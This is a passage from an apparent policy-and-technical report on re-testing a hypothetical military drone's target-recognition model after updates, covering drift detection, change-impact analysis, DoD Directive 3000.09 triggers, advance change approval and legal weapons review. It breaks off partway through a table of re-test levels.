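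The classifier may find a difference that doesn't matter. If an update moved the clock in the corner of the video, the classifier could score almost 1 using only the clock's position. The analyst should therefore look at the images that the classifier rated most likely to be new. Lists of important features are less helpful when the features come from a neural network, because "feature 175" has no plain meaning.

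### The Pentagon's drift tools

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) supplies software for these tests through its Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC). CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024) says that JATIC tests models rather than complete systems and that it started with image classification and object detection. The office had found that the department's testers lacked experience with AI and that tools were hard to use across different missions.

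JATIC's list of tools includes DataEval's shift tool, which compares operational data with training data. CDAO funds DataEval. DataEval (2026), the documentation for the August release, lists drift detection and monitoring after deployment among the library's features. The library's detectors include the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, maximum mean discrepancy, the classifier test, and one that measures how far each new image is from its nearest neighbours in the baseline.

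DataEval's *Monitor shifts in operational data* demonstrates four detectors on a public collection of everyday photographs. It compares 5,717 training images with 5,823 others from the same collection, using 512 features for each image. None of the detectors gave an alarm until the tutorial added random noise to the second group, when all four did. One detector, a classifier, scored 0.9997, above its threshold of 0.55, and another, the Cramér-von Mises test, found a shift in 508 of the 512 features.

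The tutorial then simulates a stream that becomes noisy 40 per cent of the way through and divides it into five parts. All four detectors flagged the last three parts and neither of the first two. In the field, knowing roughly when a shift began lets a programme check its records for an update, a move or a camera fault at that time.

Noise on every image is easy to detect, and photographs of cats and sofas are very different from drone video. The tutorial advises retraining a model when a detector finds drift, but this is too hasty for a weapon or a surveillance system because the shift may be harmless or may come from a fault that retraining won't fix.

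The tools are optional under CDAO's public guidance. CDAO's *Testing and Evaluation* links to JATIC and includes a self-assessment question about whether teams have tools for continuous monitoring, but it does not require them to run a particular test.

### How the tests compare

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran five detectors every day for 30 simulated days on census records that had not drifted, so every alarm was false. The table gives the average number of days with an alarm for four of the detectors.

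| Records per day | Population stability index | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | Maximum mean discrepancy | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| 300 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The population stability index gave this result because random variation, even without drift, produces an average index of roughly the number of bins minus one, divided by the number of records. With ten bins and 50 records, the average is 9 ÷ 50 = 0.18, just below Singh's threshold of 0.2. With 14 measurements to check, at least one will exceed the threshold almost every day. With 200 records, the average falls to 0.045.

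The other figures look too good, and a programme shouldn't expect to match them. A single test run daily at the 5 per cent level should average 1.5 false alarms in 30 days by chance, but the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test and maximum mean discrepancy gave far fewer.

Singh then shifted the ages in the records. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detected the change on up to 90 per cent of days and the classifier on up to 46 per cent, but maximum mean discrepancy detected almost nothing. It compared all the measurements together, using default settings, and only age had changed. It could still be a reasonable choice for image features, because a change in the scene usually affects many of them at once.

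In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) used data much closer to the drone's. They trained models to classify scenes in one collection of aerial images and tested them on two others. On the harder of the two, accuracy fell from 98.2 to 84.4 per cent for a small model and from 98.8 to 91.5 per cent for a larger one.

They then gave the detectors groups of 16, 32 or 64 images. Larger groups generally made detection more reliable, though one version of the Cramér-von Mises test had a consistently high detection rate even with 16 images. A method based on *Hellinger distance*, another measure of the gap between distributions, did poorly with small groups. The same detector could also perform differently with another model or image collection, so the invented drone's programme should try several detectors on its own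 images, including images from terrain where it knows that recall is low, before it relies on one. The experiment probably overstates how well the detectors would work in the field, because separate collections can differ in camera, location and much else, whereas a fleet's surroundings may change in only one respect.

### A single unfamiliar image

A drift test checks whether a whole batch of images has changed, while *out-of-distribution detection* checks whether a single image is unlike anything in the baseline. The two can disagree. In the invented example, a move to the desert shifts the whole stream, but no single image is unfamiliar because each resembles images in the baseline. Conversely, one image of a new kind of vehicle among 5,000 ordinary ones may be unfamiliar but has almost no effect on the batch.

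One way to find unfamiliar images is to store the features of the baseline images and measure the distance from each new image to its ten nearest neighbours among them. The software flags the image if that distance is greater than it is for 99 per cent of the baseline images. Another way is to train a network to compress and rebuild ordinary images. The network will tend to rebuild an unfamiliar image badly, and a map of the errors can show which part of the image is strange.

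Detecting a shift from a single image is much harder than detecting one from a batch. Almansour and Tonguz tested six methods on single aerial images and got AUROC scores between 0.71 and 0.77. When set to catch 95 per cent of the shifted images, the methods also flagged 83 to 88 per cent of the ordinary ones. They took less than 4 milliseconds an image, but an operator would soon ignore a warning that appeared on most ordinary frames.

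Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when unfamiliar images are rare. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 images are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 8 of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the familiar ones. It flags about 508 images, fewer than 2 per cent of them unfamiliar. It would make more sense to send these images to an analyst after the flight, as candidates for labelling, than to interrupt the operator with each one.

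### Controlling false alarms

A programme that runs many tests will get false alarms even if every test works as designed. Suppose the invented drone's programme checks ten image measurements in each of five regions every day, which makes 50 checks. If each check has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39.5%

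That is about 144 days a year. The real figure would probably be lower, because measurements such as brightness and contrast tend to move together, but it would still be high enough that staff would stop investigating.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the allowed error rate by the number of checks. Each of the 50 checks would then use a level of 0.02 per cent, and the chance of a false alarm on a given day would fall to about 1 per cent. The correction also makes each check less sensitive. For the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test with 1,000 baseline images and 100 new ones, the threshold rises from 0.17 to about 0.23, so a real gap of 0.20 would no longer raise an alarm. Singh's summary describes the same trade-off, although the study's detailed counts are the same with and without the correction.

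A less strict method controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false. It suits an analyst who already knows that something has changed and wants to know which measurements were affected. Bonferroni is better when a single alarm will trigger an expensive investigation.

Neither correction accounts for ordinary variation from day to day. The tests check whether today's images could be a random sample from the baseline, and a drone's images nearly always fail because a day's flights cover a few places in one kind of weather. A rainy day would trigger an alarm even if the baseline contained plenty of rain. The programme can avoid this by calculating the drift statistic for many past days on which audits found acceptable recall, and setting the threshold at a level that only 1 per cent of those days exceeded. The chunked mode in DataEval's library similarly sets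 limits from the variation among parts of the baseline.

### Harmful and harmless shift

A drift alarm can correctly detect a change in the images and still waste a programme's time if the model handles the new images well. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) point out in *When to Trust a PFN* that tests that do not use the correct answers are sensitive to these harmless shifts. Researchers have therefore tried to build tests that raise an alarm only when performance falls.

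The simplest of these measures the model's uncertainty. DataEval's version calculates the *entropy* of the model's probabilities for each image, which is low when one answer dominates and high when several seem plausible. It then applies a drift test to the entropy. The test gives no alarm if a change in lighting doesn't affect the model's confidence, or if a change makes the model confidently wrong, as the Air Force's experimental target recogniser was.

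Other methods measure disagreement between versions of a model. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes one called D3M. It generates many slightly different versions of a model's final layer, all consistent with the training data, and finds the version that disagrees most with the original on a new batch. Consistency with the training data limits disagreement on familiar images, so the method raises an alarm if disagreement on the new batch is higher than on nearly all familiar batches.

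The 2025 paper compared D3M with other detectors on three datasets where a shift was known to harm the model. The table shows how often each detector raised an alarm with 50 unlabelled samples, at a nominal false-alarm rate of 10 per cent.

| Method | Heart disease records from other hospitals | Everyday images, collected again | Tissue images from other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum mean discrepancy, with learned features | 27% | 5% | 69% |
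| Classifier, old data against new | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Detectron, an earlier disagreement method | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

The new set of everyday images looked so much like the old one that the two ordinary drift tests did no better than chance. The model still made more errors on the new set, and the disagreement methods usually detected the change. On the heart disease records, D3M's detection rate varied widely between runs. D3M gave fewer alarms than the other methods on separate hospital data that had changed over several years with little effect on the model's performance.

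D3M would suit a drone in some ways because it doesn't need the training data after fielding and adds little computation. But the developer has to build the special final layer into the model before the operational test, and the experiments covered classification rather than detection.

Nguyen, Bergström and their co-authors developed a related method for models that work on tables of data. Across 14 datasets, it detected harmful shifts as well as or better than 15 other methods, and it best balanced detecting those shifts with ignoring benign ones. Its mathematical guarantee of detection is much weaker than these results, because it applies only to very large shifts and none of the ten datasets the researchers checked met its main condition.

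A few true labels can remove much of the guesswork. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine them with many labels from another model, which may be wrong. For the invented drone, suppose a large model on the ground reviews 1,000 clips and concludes that the drone's model missed a vehicle in 12 per cent of them. People label another 100 random clips. The large model finds misses in 10 per cent of these, but the people find them in 16 per cent. The large model is therefore finding too few, and the corrected estimate is:

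12% + (16% − 10%) = 18%

The correction works even if the large model is poor, although a better model makes the estimate more precise. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to images, with 1 labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The error rate passed the acceptable limit at step 600. The combined method gave an alarm at about step 760, and a method that used only the true labels gave one at about step 800. A method with no labels never gave an alarm. The limit on the chance of a false alarm covers the whole monitoring period, however often the programme checks, but the default settings put that limit at 25 per cent.

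The method becomes slower to detect changes the longer a system is in service, because it tracks the average error since monitoring began. If the drone's miss rate were 10 per cent for 20 months and then jumped to 18 per cent, the average would take another 33 months to pass 15 per cent. The programme would need to restart the average regularly or also use a cumulative-sum chart.

Some newer methods also try to identify the type of shift. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a method by Prinster and colleagues that adapts to mild changes in the inputs, raises an alarm for harmful ones, and then diagnoses the cause as either concept drift or an extreme change in the inputs. According to the same paper, such methods stop at detection without connecting an alarm to any response procedure.

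### Gradual and deliberate change

A slow change can escape a test that compares each week with the week before. Suppose the invented drone's desert share rises from 10 to 50 per cent over 40 weeks, one percentage point a week, while the temperate share falls by the same amount. The population stability index between one week and the next is never more than about 0.001. Against the original test mix, it passes 0.2 in week 17, when the predicted recall is 85.2 per cent. A week later, recall would drop below the required 85 per cent. (The timing is lucky, since nothing connects the usual threshold of 0.2 to this drone's requirement.)

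The programme should compare new data with a fixed baseline, which can't drift along with the data. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) does this with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test that compares a moving window of recent scores with a fixed reference. After a permanent change in conditions, a fixed baseline will trigger an alarm every day, and the programme will eventually have to replace it. It should do so only after an audit has shown that the model works acceptably in the new conditions, and it should keep the old baseline for comparison.

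Deliberate changes are harder to detect because they may affect very few images. An enemy might disguise the vehicles that matter most to the mission. If these appear in 2 per cent of the drone's images and the other images stay the same, the largest gap in a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test can be no more than 0.02 plus random variation. The threshold with 100 new images was 0.17. With equal numbers of old and new images, the programme would need more than 13,000 of each for a gap of 0.02 to be significant at the 1 per cent level.

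The disguise also covers only a small part of each image, and the features mostly describe the ground around it. An analyst can make a change in the vehicles easier to see by calculating features for each detected object instead of for the whole image. But the model draws no box around a vehicle it misses, so this comparison leaves out the vehicles that were disguised successfully.

Laboratory results show that a small change in the data can have a large effect on a model. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) repeated a well-known 2019 comparison of drift tests, using batches of 1,000 images. On small colour photographs, the tests detected about 60 per cent of cases in which both the images and the mix of classes had changed. When the changes were *adversarial*, meaning calculated to mislead a model, two versions of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detected none and maximum mean discrepancy detected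 7 per cent, or one case in 15. Such changes alter the model's answer while leaving the overall statistics of the image's pixels almost the same.

These figures don't predict how often a drift test would miss real camouflage, because an enemy in the field usually can't edit a drone's images pixel by pixel, and nets or paint are cruder. But an enemy who learns what the programme monitors can try to keep those measurements normal. DataEval states that its library does not address adversarial robustness. To detect deliberate deception, the programme has to rely more on random audits, patrol reports and intelligence about the enemy's methods, because these can show that a vehicle was present even when the images and the model's output looked normal.

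## Deciding which changes require re-testing

A programme may learn of a change from a drift alarm, an audit, a unit's report or its own update schedule. Repeating the whole operational test after every change would be safest, but a programme that retrains its model every month might never finish a test before the next version arrived. It needs a way to determine which test results still apply after a change.

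### Change-impact analysis

Safety engineers use *change-impact analysis* for this. It has four steps:

1. Identify exactly what changed.
2. Trace which components, people and procedures depend on it.
3. Find the test claims that relied on the old state.
4. Decide whether each claim still holds or needs new evidence.

Jaradat, Graydon and Bate (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, proposed a way to automate part of the third step. Each piece of evidence carries a list of the inputs used to produce it, with the version of each. When an input changes, software searches the lists and flags any evidence that came from an older version. If the lists also show how each input was produced, the search can follow the chain further back. In their example, engineers move some tasks from one part of the software in a heavy vehicle's fuel gauge to another,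 and the search flags an earlier analysis of whether the program could lock up. The three researchers had not yet built the tool or tried it on a real project.

An analyst could list the main claims from the hypothetical surveillance drone's operational test and check them after the developer retrains the model.

| Claim from the test | What it relied on | Status after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| The model finds at least 85% of vehicles | Model, threshold, camera, terrain | Unknown until testers measure it again |
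| The drone and its operator together find enough vehicles | All of the above, plus the screen and the operator's training | Unknown, because operators may face different errors |
| A detection reaches the screen within two seconds | Model size, processor, radio link | Holds if a bench check shows that the new model runs as fast |
| The drone flies home if it loses its radio link | Flight and navigation software | Holds if that software is separate from the model |

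Retraining therefore calls for new detection tests but probably no new test of the flight home.

Some claims depend on assumptions about people or surroundings. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (Cheng, Doan and colleagues, 2022) describes a driverless factory vehicle that brakes when its camera model detects an obstacle. The vehicle's safety argument treats a false detection as harmless because it assumes that anything behind the vehicle stays far enough back to stop. That claim could fail if the factory moved the vehicle to a floor where traffic follows more closely, even if the model and its error rate stayed the same. Similarly, the drone's test report might assume that a false detection wastes only a few seconds of an operator's time. That assumption would fail if an artillery unit began firing without waiting for the operator to check the detection.

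Cheng and colleagues attach searchable tags such as "braking distance" to each piece of evidence, and turn some claims into formulas that a computer can check. If a search after a change shows that all the evidence remains valid, engineers update the records and stop. If some of it is no longer valid, they try to repair it, for example by collecting more data. If the argument no longer fits the system, people have to restructure it.

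Even when all the evidence seems valid, the researchers suggest that engineers may need to repeat some tests in case the argument has gaps. This is good advice for machine learning, because a list of dependencies includes only the known ones. If nobody has noticed that the drone's model relies on shadows to recognise trucks, a search of the list will not flag a switch to flying at noon, when shadows are shortest.

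### Nine common changes

The table applies the analysis to nine changes that the drone's programme might face.

| Change | Likely failure | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained weights (the model's learned parameters) | The model finds more vehicles on average but loses a type it used to find | Results for each vehicle type and condition on data withheld from the developer |
| Model compression | The smaller model misses small or distant vehicles | Output from both versions on the same images, using the aircraft's processor |
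| New threshold | Fewer false detections but more misses, or the reverse | A recount of stored test results at the new threshold, and a short trial with operators |
| New sensor | Vehicles differ in size, colour or sharpness from those in the training images | Flights with the old and new cameras over the same vehicles |
| Surrounding software | Images reach the model late, resized or in the wrong format | The reference sample run through the whole chain, with a check of timing |
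| New target type | The model ignores the new type or confuses it with something else | Labelled examples of the new type and of similar civilian objects, then an operational test of the new task |
| New theatre | Terrain, traffic, weather or jamming differs from the tests | Baseline results for similar conditions, a local audit, and flights in conditions the baseline lacks |
| New operator procedures | Operators overlook more misses or accept more false detections | A trial with typical operators at the new workload |
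| New enemy countermeasures | The model misses disguised vehicles or marks decoys | Flights over copies of the disguise, based on intelligence or captured equipment |

A new confidence threshold is usually the easiest change to assess. If testers stored the model's confidence for every object, including those below the old threshold, an analyst can recalculate recall and precision without another flight. Operators still need a trial, because people who see fewer false detections may check each detection less carefully.

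Compression can do more damage than a model's average performance shows. Suppose the original model found 900 of the 1,000 test vehicles and the compressed one finds 895. The compressed model may miss 45 vehicles that the original found and find 40 that the original missed. If most of those 45 are motorcycles, the drone will be much worse for a unit that hunts motorcycles. The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 requires testers to consider the effects of compression or conversion when a programme puts a model on different platforms.

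*The missing link* (2021), a paper on self-driving cars, explains why retraining a model is easier to handle than adding a new target type. In the safety argument it proposes, the claims depend on the task, such as detecting pedestrians. After retraining, only the model's measured performance limits need checking again, and testers can reuse the test datasets. A new target type changes the task, so the programme first has to define good performance and collect test data for it. Retraining still needs more scrutiny than an ordinary software repair. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield and colleagues, 2021) accepts normal procedures for changes to conventional components but considers it "almost certain" that changes to machine-learning components need additional checks.

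A programme can reduce re-testing of the software around the model through *code isolation*, which keeps critical software separate from the rest. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), testers can then run smaller tests on noncritical changes. But isolation protects the model only if engineers classify everything that handles its images as critical. For example, an error in a program that resizes video could make every vehicle harder to recognise, even though the program may look like a minor utility.

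AI tools that write code are likely to increase the number of such changes. A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, as Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*. Software teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test code. That record would help with the first step of change-impact analysis, but a reviewer can approve a code change without measuring its effect on recall.

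New operator procedures are easy to overlook because the software stays the same. In the earlier audit, the model found 164 of 200 vehicles and the operators noticed another 10, for a combined rate of 87 per cent. If each operator now watches four drones and the operators notice only 2 of the vehicles the model misses, the combined rate falls to 83 per cent.

Units also find new uses for equipment. The same guidebook gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for static targets such as buildings, which crews later learned to use against moving vehicles. Human crews could adjust their technique as they learned, but an autonomous system may have no operator in continuous control to compensate if it is poorly suited to the new task, so testers have to provide more of the evidence that it works.

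### Testing after a change under Directive 3000.09

For weapons, the programme's analysis has to satisfy Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Section 3.c requires the department to collect system data after the initial operational test, as the operational test director directs. Any further changes to the weapon must undergo "appropriate" verification, validation, testing and evaluation to ensure that the changes have not degraded critical safety features. *Verification* checks that engineers built the system to its specification, and *validation* checks that it does its intended job.

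The section then sets more specific requirements:

- Testers use the "best-available DoD means and methods" to check that software changes have not degraded those features.
- They use automated tools, such as modelling and simulation, whenever feasible.
- The tests identify any new operating states and other relevant changes.
- As the operational test director directs, each new or revised operating state undergoes "appropriate and tailored" additional tests.
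- Also as the director directs, changes to the state transition matrix "may require" a further operational test of the whole system.

An *operating state* is one or more variables that reflect the system's status. The *state transition matrix* describes how the system can move from one state to another. An armed drone might have states for searching, tracking, attacking and returning. If engineers added a state for circling a damaged target, testers would have to examine how the drone behaves in it. If they let the drone go directly from searching to attacking, they would change the matrix, and the director could order a new test of the whole weapon.

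These categories suit software with distinct modes better than they suit a neural network. After its model is retrained, a drone can have the same four states and permitted transitions but switch from tracking to attacking the wrong vehicles. The requirement to test "any further changes" still covers retraining, so a programme cannot skip the tests just because the list of states is the same. The programme must decide what "appropriate" means unless the director specifies it.

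The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* specifically required a regression test, which repeats earlier tests to find out whether anything has stopped working. The less specific wording of the current 2023 version lets testers adopt better methods as they appear, but no longer guarantees that anyone will repeat the old tests.

Section 3.c covers changes to the system, so moving an unchanged weapon to a new theatre does not clearly trigger it. That case comes under the monitoring duty in Section 3.d, which extends to the operational environment.

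### When a modified weapon needs a new senior review

Some autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Under paragraph 1.2.c(2), a modified version of an approved weapon needs both approvals again if any of the following "substantially differ" from those of the approved weapon:

- system algorithms
- intended mission sets
- intended operational environments
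- intended target sets
- expected adversarial countermeasures

The difference must also be large enough that the modified weapon falls "outside the scope of what was previously approved". Paragraph 1.2.c(1) separately requires a review when a modification turns a non-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one. Commanders also need specific approval to modify an exempt weapon, such as a semi-autonomous one, to operate outside its exemption.

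The directive does not define "substantially differ". The drone's move to the desert shows how hard the phrase is to apply, but only by analogy, because the directive excludes unarmed platforms. The same difficulty would arise if an armed, autonomous version with the same test results passed its senior review and its unit then moved from a region where a tenth of the vehicles are in the desert to one where half are.

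The text is consistent with arguments both for and against a new review. One official could argue that no review is necessary because the testers flew over desert, and the approving officials could see that recall there was only 66 per cent but approved the weapon anyway. Another could answer that they approved a weapon with 90 per cent recall overall. With half of the vehicles in the desert, expected recall is about 79 per cent, below the 85 per cent requirement.

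Whether the move requires re-testing would depend on the written scope of the approval. Approval for "temperate, urban and desert terrain" would cover the move, but approval only for regions where no more than 29 per cent of vehicles are in the desert, the share at which expected recall drops to 85 per cent, would not, and a junior analyst could establish that in a few minutes. Since the directive is mainly concerned with unintended engagements, the approval should also limit how often the weapon may select a civilian vehicle by mistake, because the weapon could make this mistake more often in the desert while staying within its recall limit.

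To decide whether retraining has changed a weapon's "system algorithms" under the directive, it is more sensible to ask whether the weapon now selects targets differently than to rely on the glossary of Manual 5000.101. The glossary defines an algorithm as a mathematical process that creates a model when run on data. By that definition, retraining produces a new model with the old algorithm, so a programme could argue that even a large change in behaviour does not count. But the manual's glossary does not govern the directive, and this reading would defeat much of the purpose of the directive's paragraph.

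The paragraph is clearer about gradual change. It makes the weapon that officials approved the baseline for judging a modified one, so a programme cannot avoid a review by making a series of small changes and comparing each version only with the one before. Programmes that are unsure whether a weapon needs senior approval can ask the department's Autonomous Weapon System Working Group.

The phrase is a reasonable standard for deciding whether senior officials should review a weapon again, provided that they recorded what they approved. It is a poor guide to when engineers should test again, because a change far too small to count as substantial in this sense can still need testing.

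### Fixed triggers and case-by-case judgement

A *fixed trigger* sets off a re-test when a stated event occurs, a measurement passes a limit or a date arrives. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written partly by staff from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, uses both events and dates. It calls for reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes, and after anybody identifies a potential risk that the programme had not anticipated. Reassessing at regular intervals can catch a change that nobody reported.

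Fixed triggers are hard for a manager under schedule pressure to explain away, but they should specify the size of the audit as well as the fall in recall, because a small audit is more likely to set them off by chance. Suppose the drone's trigger is a measured recall of 85 per cent or less, five points below the baseline, and true recall is still 90 per cent. With 50 independent vehicles in each monthly audit, chance alone would set off the trigger in about 12 per cent of months, or roughly three times in two years. With 200 vehicles, this would happen about once in five years.

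With *case-by-case judgement*, an official or a board reads the change-impact analysis and decides whether to re-test. People can weigh facts that no rule anticipated, such as a new camera whose images match the old ones almost exactly. But two boards may treat the same change differently, and a board that meets monthly will delay an urgent update. Written reasons would let an outside reviewer compare decisions and would give the next board a precedent.

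Judgement works best after a fixed trigger has required someone to review the change. For the invented drone, any new model file, camera, theatre or task could require the programme to complete a change-impact analysis within a set number of days, after which the board would choose the tests. This would prevent a manager from ignoring a change without making the programme repeat a full operational test after every minor update.

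### Changes approved in advance

A programme that expects regular updates can ask for approval of the whole series at the start. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already allows this for medical device software that uses AI. A manufacturer submits a *predetermined change control plan* with its application to sell a device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes and the methods for developing, validating and installing them, and assess their impact. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

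The permission covers only modifications that follow the authorised plan and stay within the device's intended use, Healthcare Dive reported. In *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*, the law firm Foley & Lardner lists changes to performance measures, device inputs and certain uses as suitable for a plan.

A similar plan for the drone might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Possible content for the drone |
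|---|---|
| Planned modifications | Monthly retraining on new field images, with the same camera, vehicle types and model design |
| Method | Testers run each version on withheld data. Units install it only if overall recall is at least 85%, no terrain shows a significant fall from the baseline, and false detections of civilian vehicles have not increased |
| Impact assessment | The new model may lose a rare vehicle type or surprise operators with new errors, so every drone keeps the previous version on board |

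A new camera or a missile would fall outside this plan and go to the board. The plan should compare every version with the original baseline. If it allowed each version to be two percentage points worse than the last, recall could fall from 90 to 80 per cent in five updates even though every update passed.

Advance approval lets people debate what performance is acceptable before anyone is waiting for an update. It also gives developers a reason to define their changes narrowly, because vague plans are harder to approve. But it requires a lot of work at the start, some of it on updates that the programme may never make.

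The directive appears to allow this approach. Under paragraph 4.1, a weapon needs no new senior review if a previous approval covers it, so officials could approve a scope that includes a defined series of updates. Each update would still need testing under Section 3.c.

### What does not carry over from medicine

An enemy, unlike a disease, may study the model meant to detect it and change its appearance to defeat that model. A plan therefore cannot list camouflage that appears after it is written. It could approve a method for responding, such as retraining on images of newly disguised vehicles, followed by a fixed set of tests on civilian vehicles. Officials would then be approving changes without knowing their content, so these changes deserve tighter limits than routine retraining.

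Checking an update after installation is also harder in war. A hospital can often compare a model's answer with a biopsy or a later scan, but the team responsible for the drone may never learn what was on the road. More of the evidence therefore has to come from tests before installation.

The approving bodies also differ, because the FDA does not make or sell the devices it reviews, while the Pentagon buys and uses the weapons whose modifications it approves. The operational test director is the nearest thing to an independent regulator, but reviews the plans only of programmes on the oversight list. For other programmes, a service would have to give the decision to somebody outside the programme office to get even part of that independence.

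Finally, a medical plan relies on a stable intended use. Military units improvise, as the crews with the GBU-12 did, and an urgent mission may leave no time to ask whether the plan covers a new use. The drone's software could at least warn the operator when a flight leaves the approved region or altitude.

### Legal review of modified weapons

A modification may also require another legal review of the weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare. According to *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I*, guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, new weapons include an existing weapon after a modification that alters its function, and a weapon modified after it has passed a review.

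The United States is not a party to the protocol but requires reviews as a matter of policy. Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, two US Army lawyers, set out the rules in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. DoD Directive 2311.01 requires a legal review of all new or modified weapons, and Directive 3000.09 repeats this requirement for modified autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Under the Army's own regulation, which has a higher threshold for changes in the field, soldiers invalidate the original legal opinion if they substantially change the weapon's intended use or anticipated effects.

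Legal reviewers ask whether the weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a prohibited category. Retraining a target-recognition model is most likely to affect the answer to the second question. Suppose an enemy covers its tanks with tyres and developers retrain an armed drone to recognise them. The new model finds far more of the tanks, but it also marks 9 of every 100 farm trucks carrying tyres as military, up from 2. The error rate on trucks matters most for the review, and a lawyer who saw only the higher recall would miss it.

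Britain extends legal review to equipment that does not fire. According to the UK government's *UK weapon reviews* (2016), target acquisition equipment and software for processing target data require review, and new uses of existing equipment may too. A British version of the surveillance drone could therefore need legal review even though it carries no weapon.

McKee and Colclough also use the example of tanks covered with tyres, and argue that the Army's central review office cannot keep pace with updates that a unit may need within hours. They suggest three reforms:

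- Legal advisers in units could carry out preliminary reviews.
- Headquarters could review a base system once and let lawyers in the theatre review its modifications.
- The central office could set up a faster board, with software to help it sort cases by priority.

They do not settle when retraining on new enemy tactics should require a new review. Their second reform is close to approval in advance and looks the most promising, because the first review could set limits that lawyers in the theatre then apply. Faster legal review would achieve little, however, if the lawyers had no test results for the new version. A theatre that can retrain a model in hours also needs the test data and staff to evaluate it that quickly.

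Urgency does not clearly remove the duty to conduct a legal review. The 2012 directive let the deputy secretary waive most of the requirements for senior approval but expressly excluded the legal review. The 2023 version omits that exclusion, so a waiver could cover the senior officials' check that a review is complete. The services still have a separate duty to conduct the review under paragraph 2.9.c.

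### Systems that learn in use

Most of these rules depend on a person releasing each new version. A system that learns in use changes its own parameters during operations, so there may be no release at which to test it. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook notes that such systems are not yet widespread and warns that test results for them are only a "snapshot". It gives the hypothetical example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. This might help in a forest but keep the vehicle off brown ground that it could cross safely. A system may also forget its training for rare but important situations after a long run of ordinary ones.

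The guidebook also describes risks in refusing the technology. An enemy could exploit a static system that always responds the same way, and outdated test procedures could delay a useful system. Someone who thinks adaptation will decide battles may accept weaker test evidence in return for a system that can adapt.

Lawyers disagree about whether such learning makes a new weapon. Some argue that any change in a weapon's behaviour, whatever caused it, modifies the weapon and so requires another review. Others argue that the system is only getting better at the job lawyers already reviewed, as a gunner does with practice. The answer should depend on what the system learns. The original review probably still applies if the system learns to keep its camera steady in wind, but if it learns to identify military vehicles by different features, it may attack things the lawyers never considered.

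Many legal scholars favour periodic reviews after fielding, because nobody can predict everything a system might learn. The objection is that Article 36 requires states to decide whether a weapon is lawful before they adopt it. If a system learned after every flight and lawyers reviewed it monthly, it could fly for weeks with unreviewed behaviour. Periodic reviews are easier to defend when fixed software limits what the system can learn, for example by preventing it from adding a type of target.

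Manual 5000.101 excludes *reinforcement learning*, in which software learns by trial and error, until test procedures mature. Civilian regulators have also been cautious. According to an FDA official quoted by Healthcare Dive, the agency had authorised change control plans by November 2024 but no device that adapts in use.

Learning in use would also increase the number of versions that need testing. If 40 drones each learned from their own flights for a month, the programme would have 40 different models, and the test report would not cover any of them. The invented programme could avoid this by keeping each drone's model fixed in flight, collecting the images, retraining one model centrally and testing it before sending it to the fleet. Units would wait days for an improvement that a learning drone might make in minutes. For a system that helps choose what to attack, that delay is worth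 accepting until testers can show that what the system learns stays within limits.

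## Deciding how much to test again

Once a programme knows that a change needs testing, it has to decide how much to test. If it tests too little, it could send a worse model to every drone in the fleet. Testing too much delays useful updates and takes up staff and range time that another change may need more.

### Five levels of re-test

The table sets out five levels in rough order of cost, with made-up staff times for the invented surveillance drone.

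| Level | What testers do | Staff time | When the programme can stop there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated regression test | Software reruns stored images and compares the new output with the old | 1 day | Nobody meant the change to affect detections, and output and timing match |
| Model test | They score the new model on the independent test dataset | 10 days | Only the model changed, no important condition got worse, and operators will see a similar number and kind of errors |
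| Integration test | They run the model on the drone's own processor, with its camera, radio link and screen | 20 days | The parts exchange data correctly and on time, and the operators' task is the same |
| Simulation | They fly a virtual drone through rare or dangerous conditions | 40 days | The simulator has matched live flights in similar conditions, and the result clears the requirement by more than the simulator's known error |
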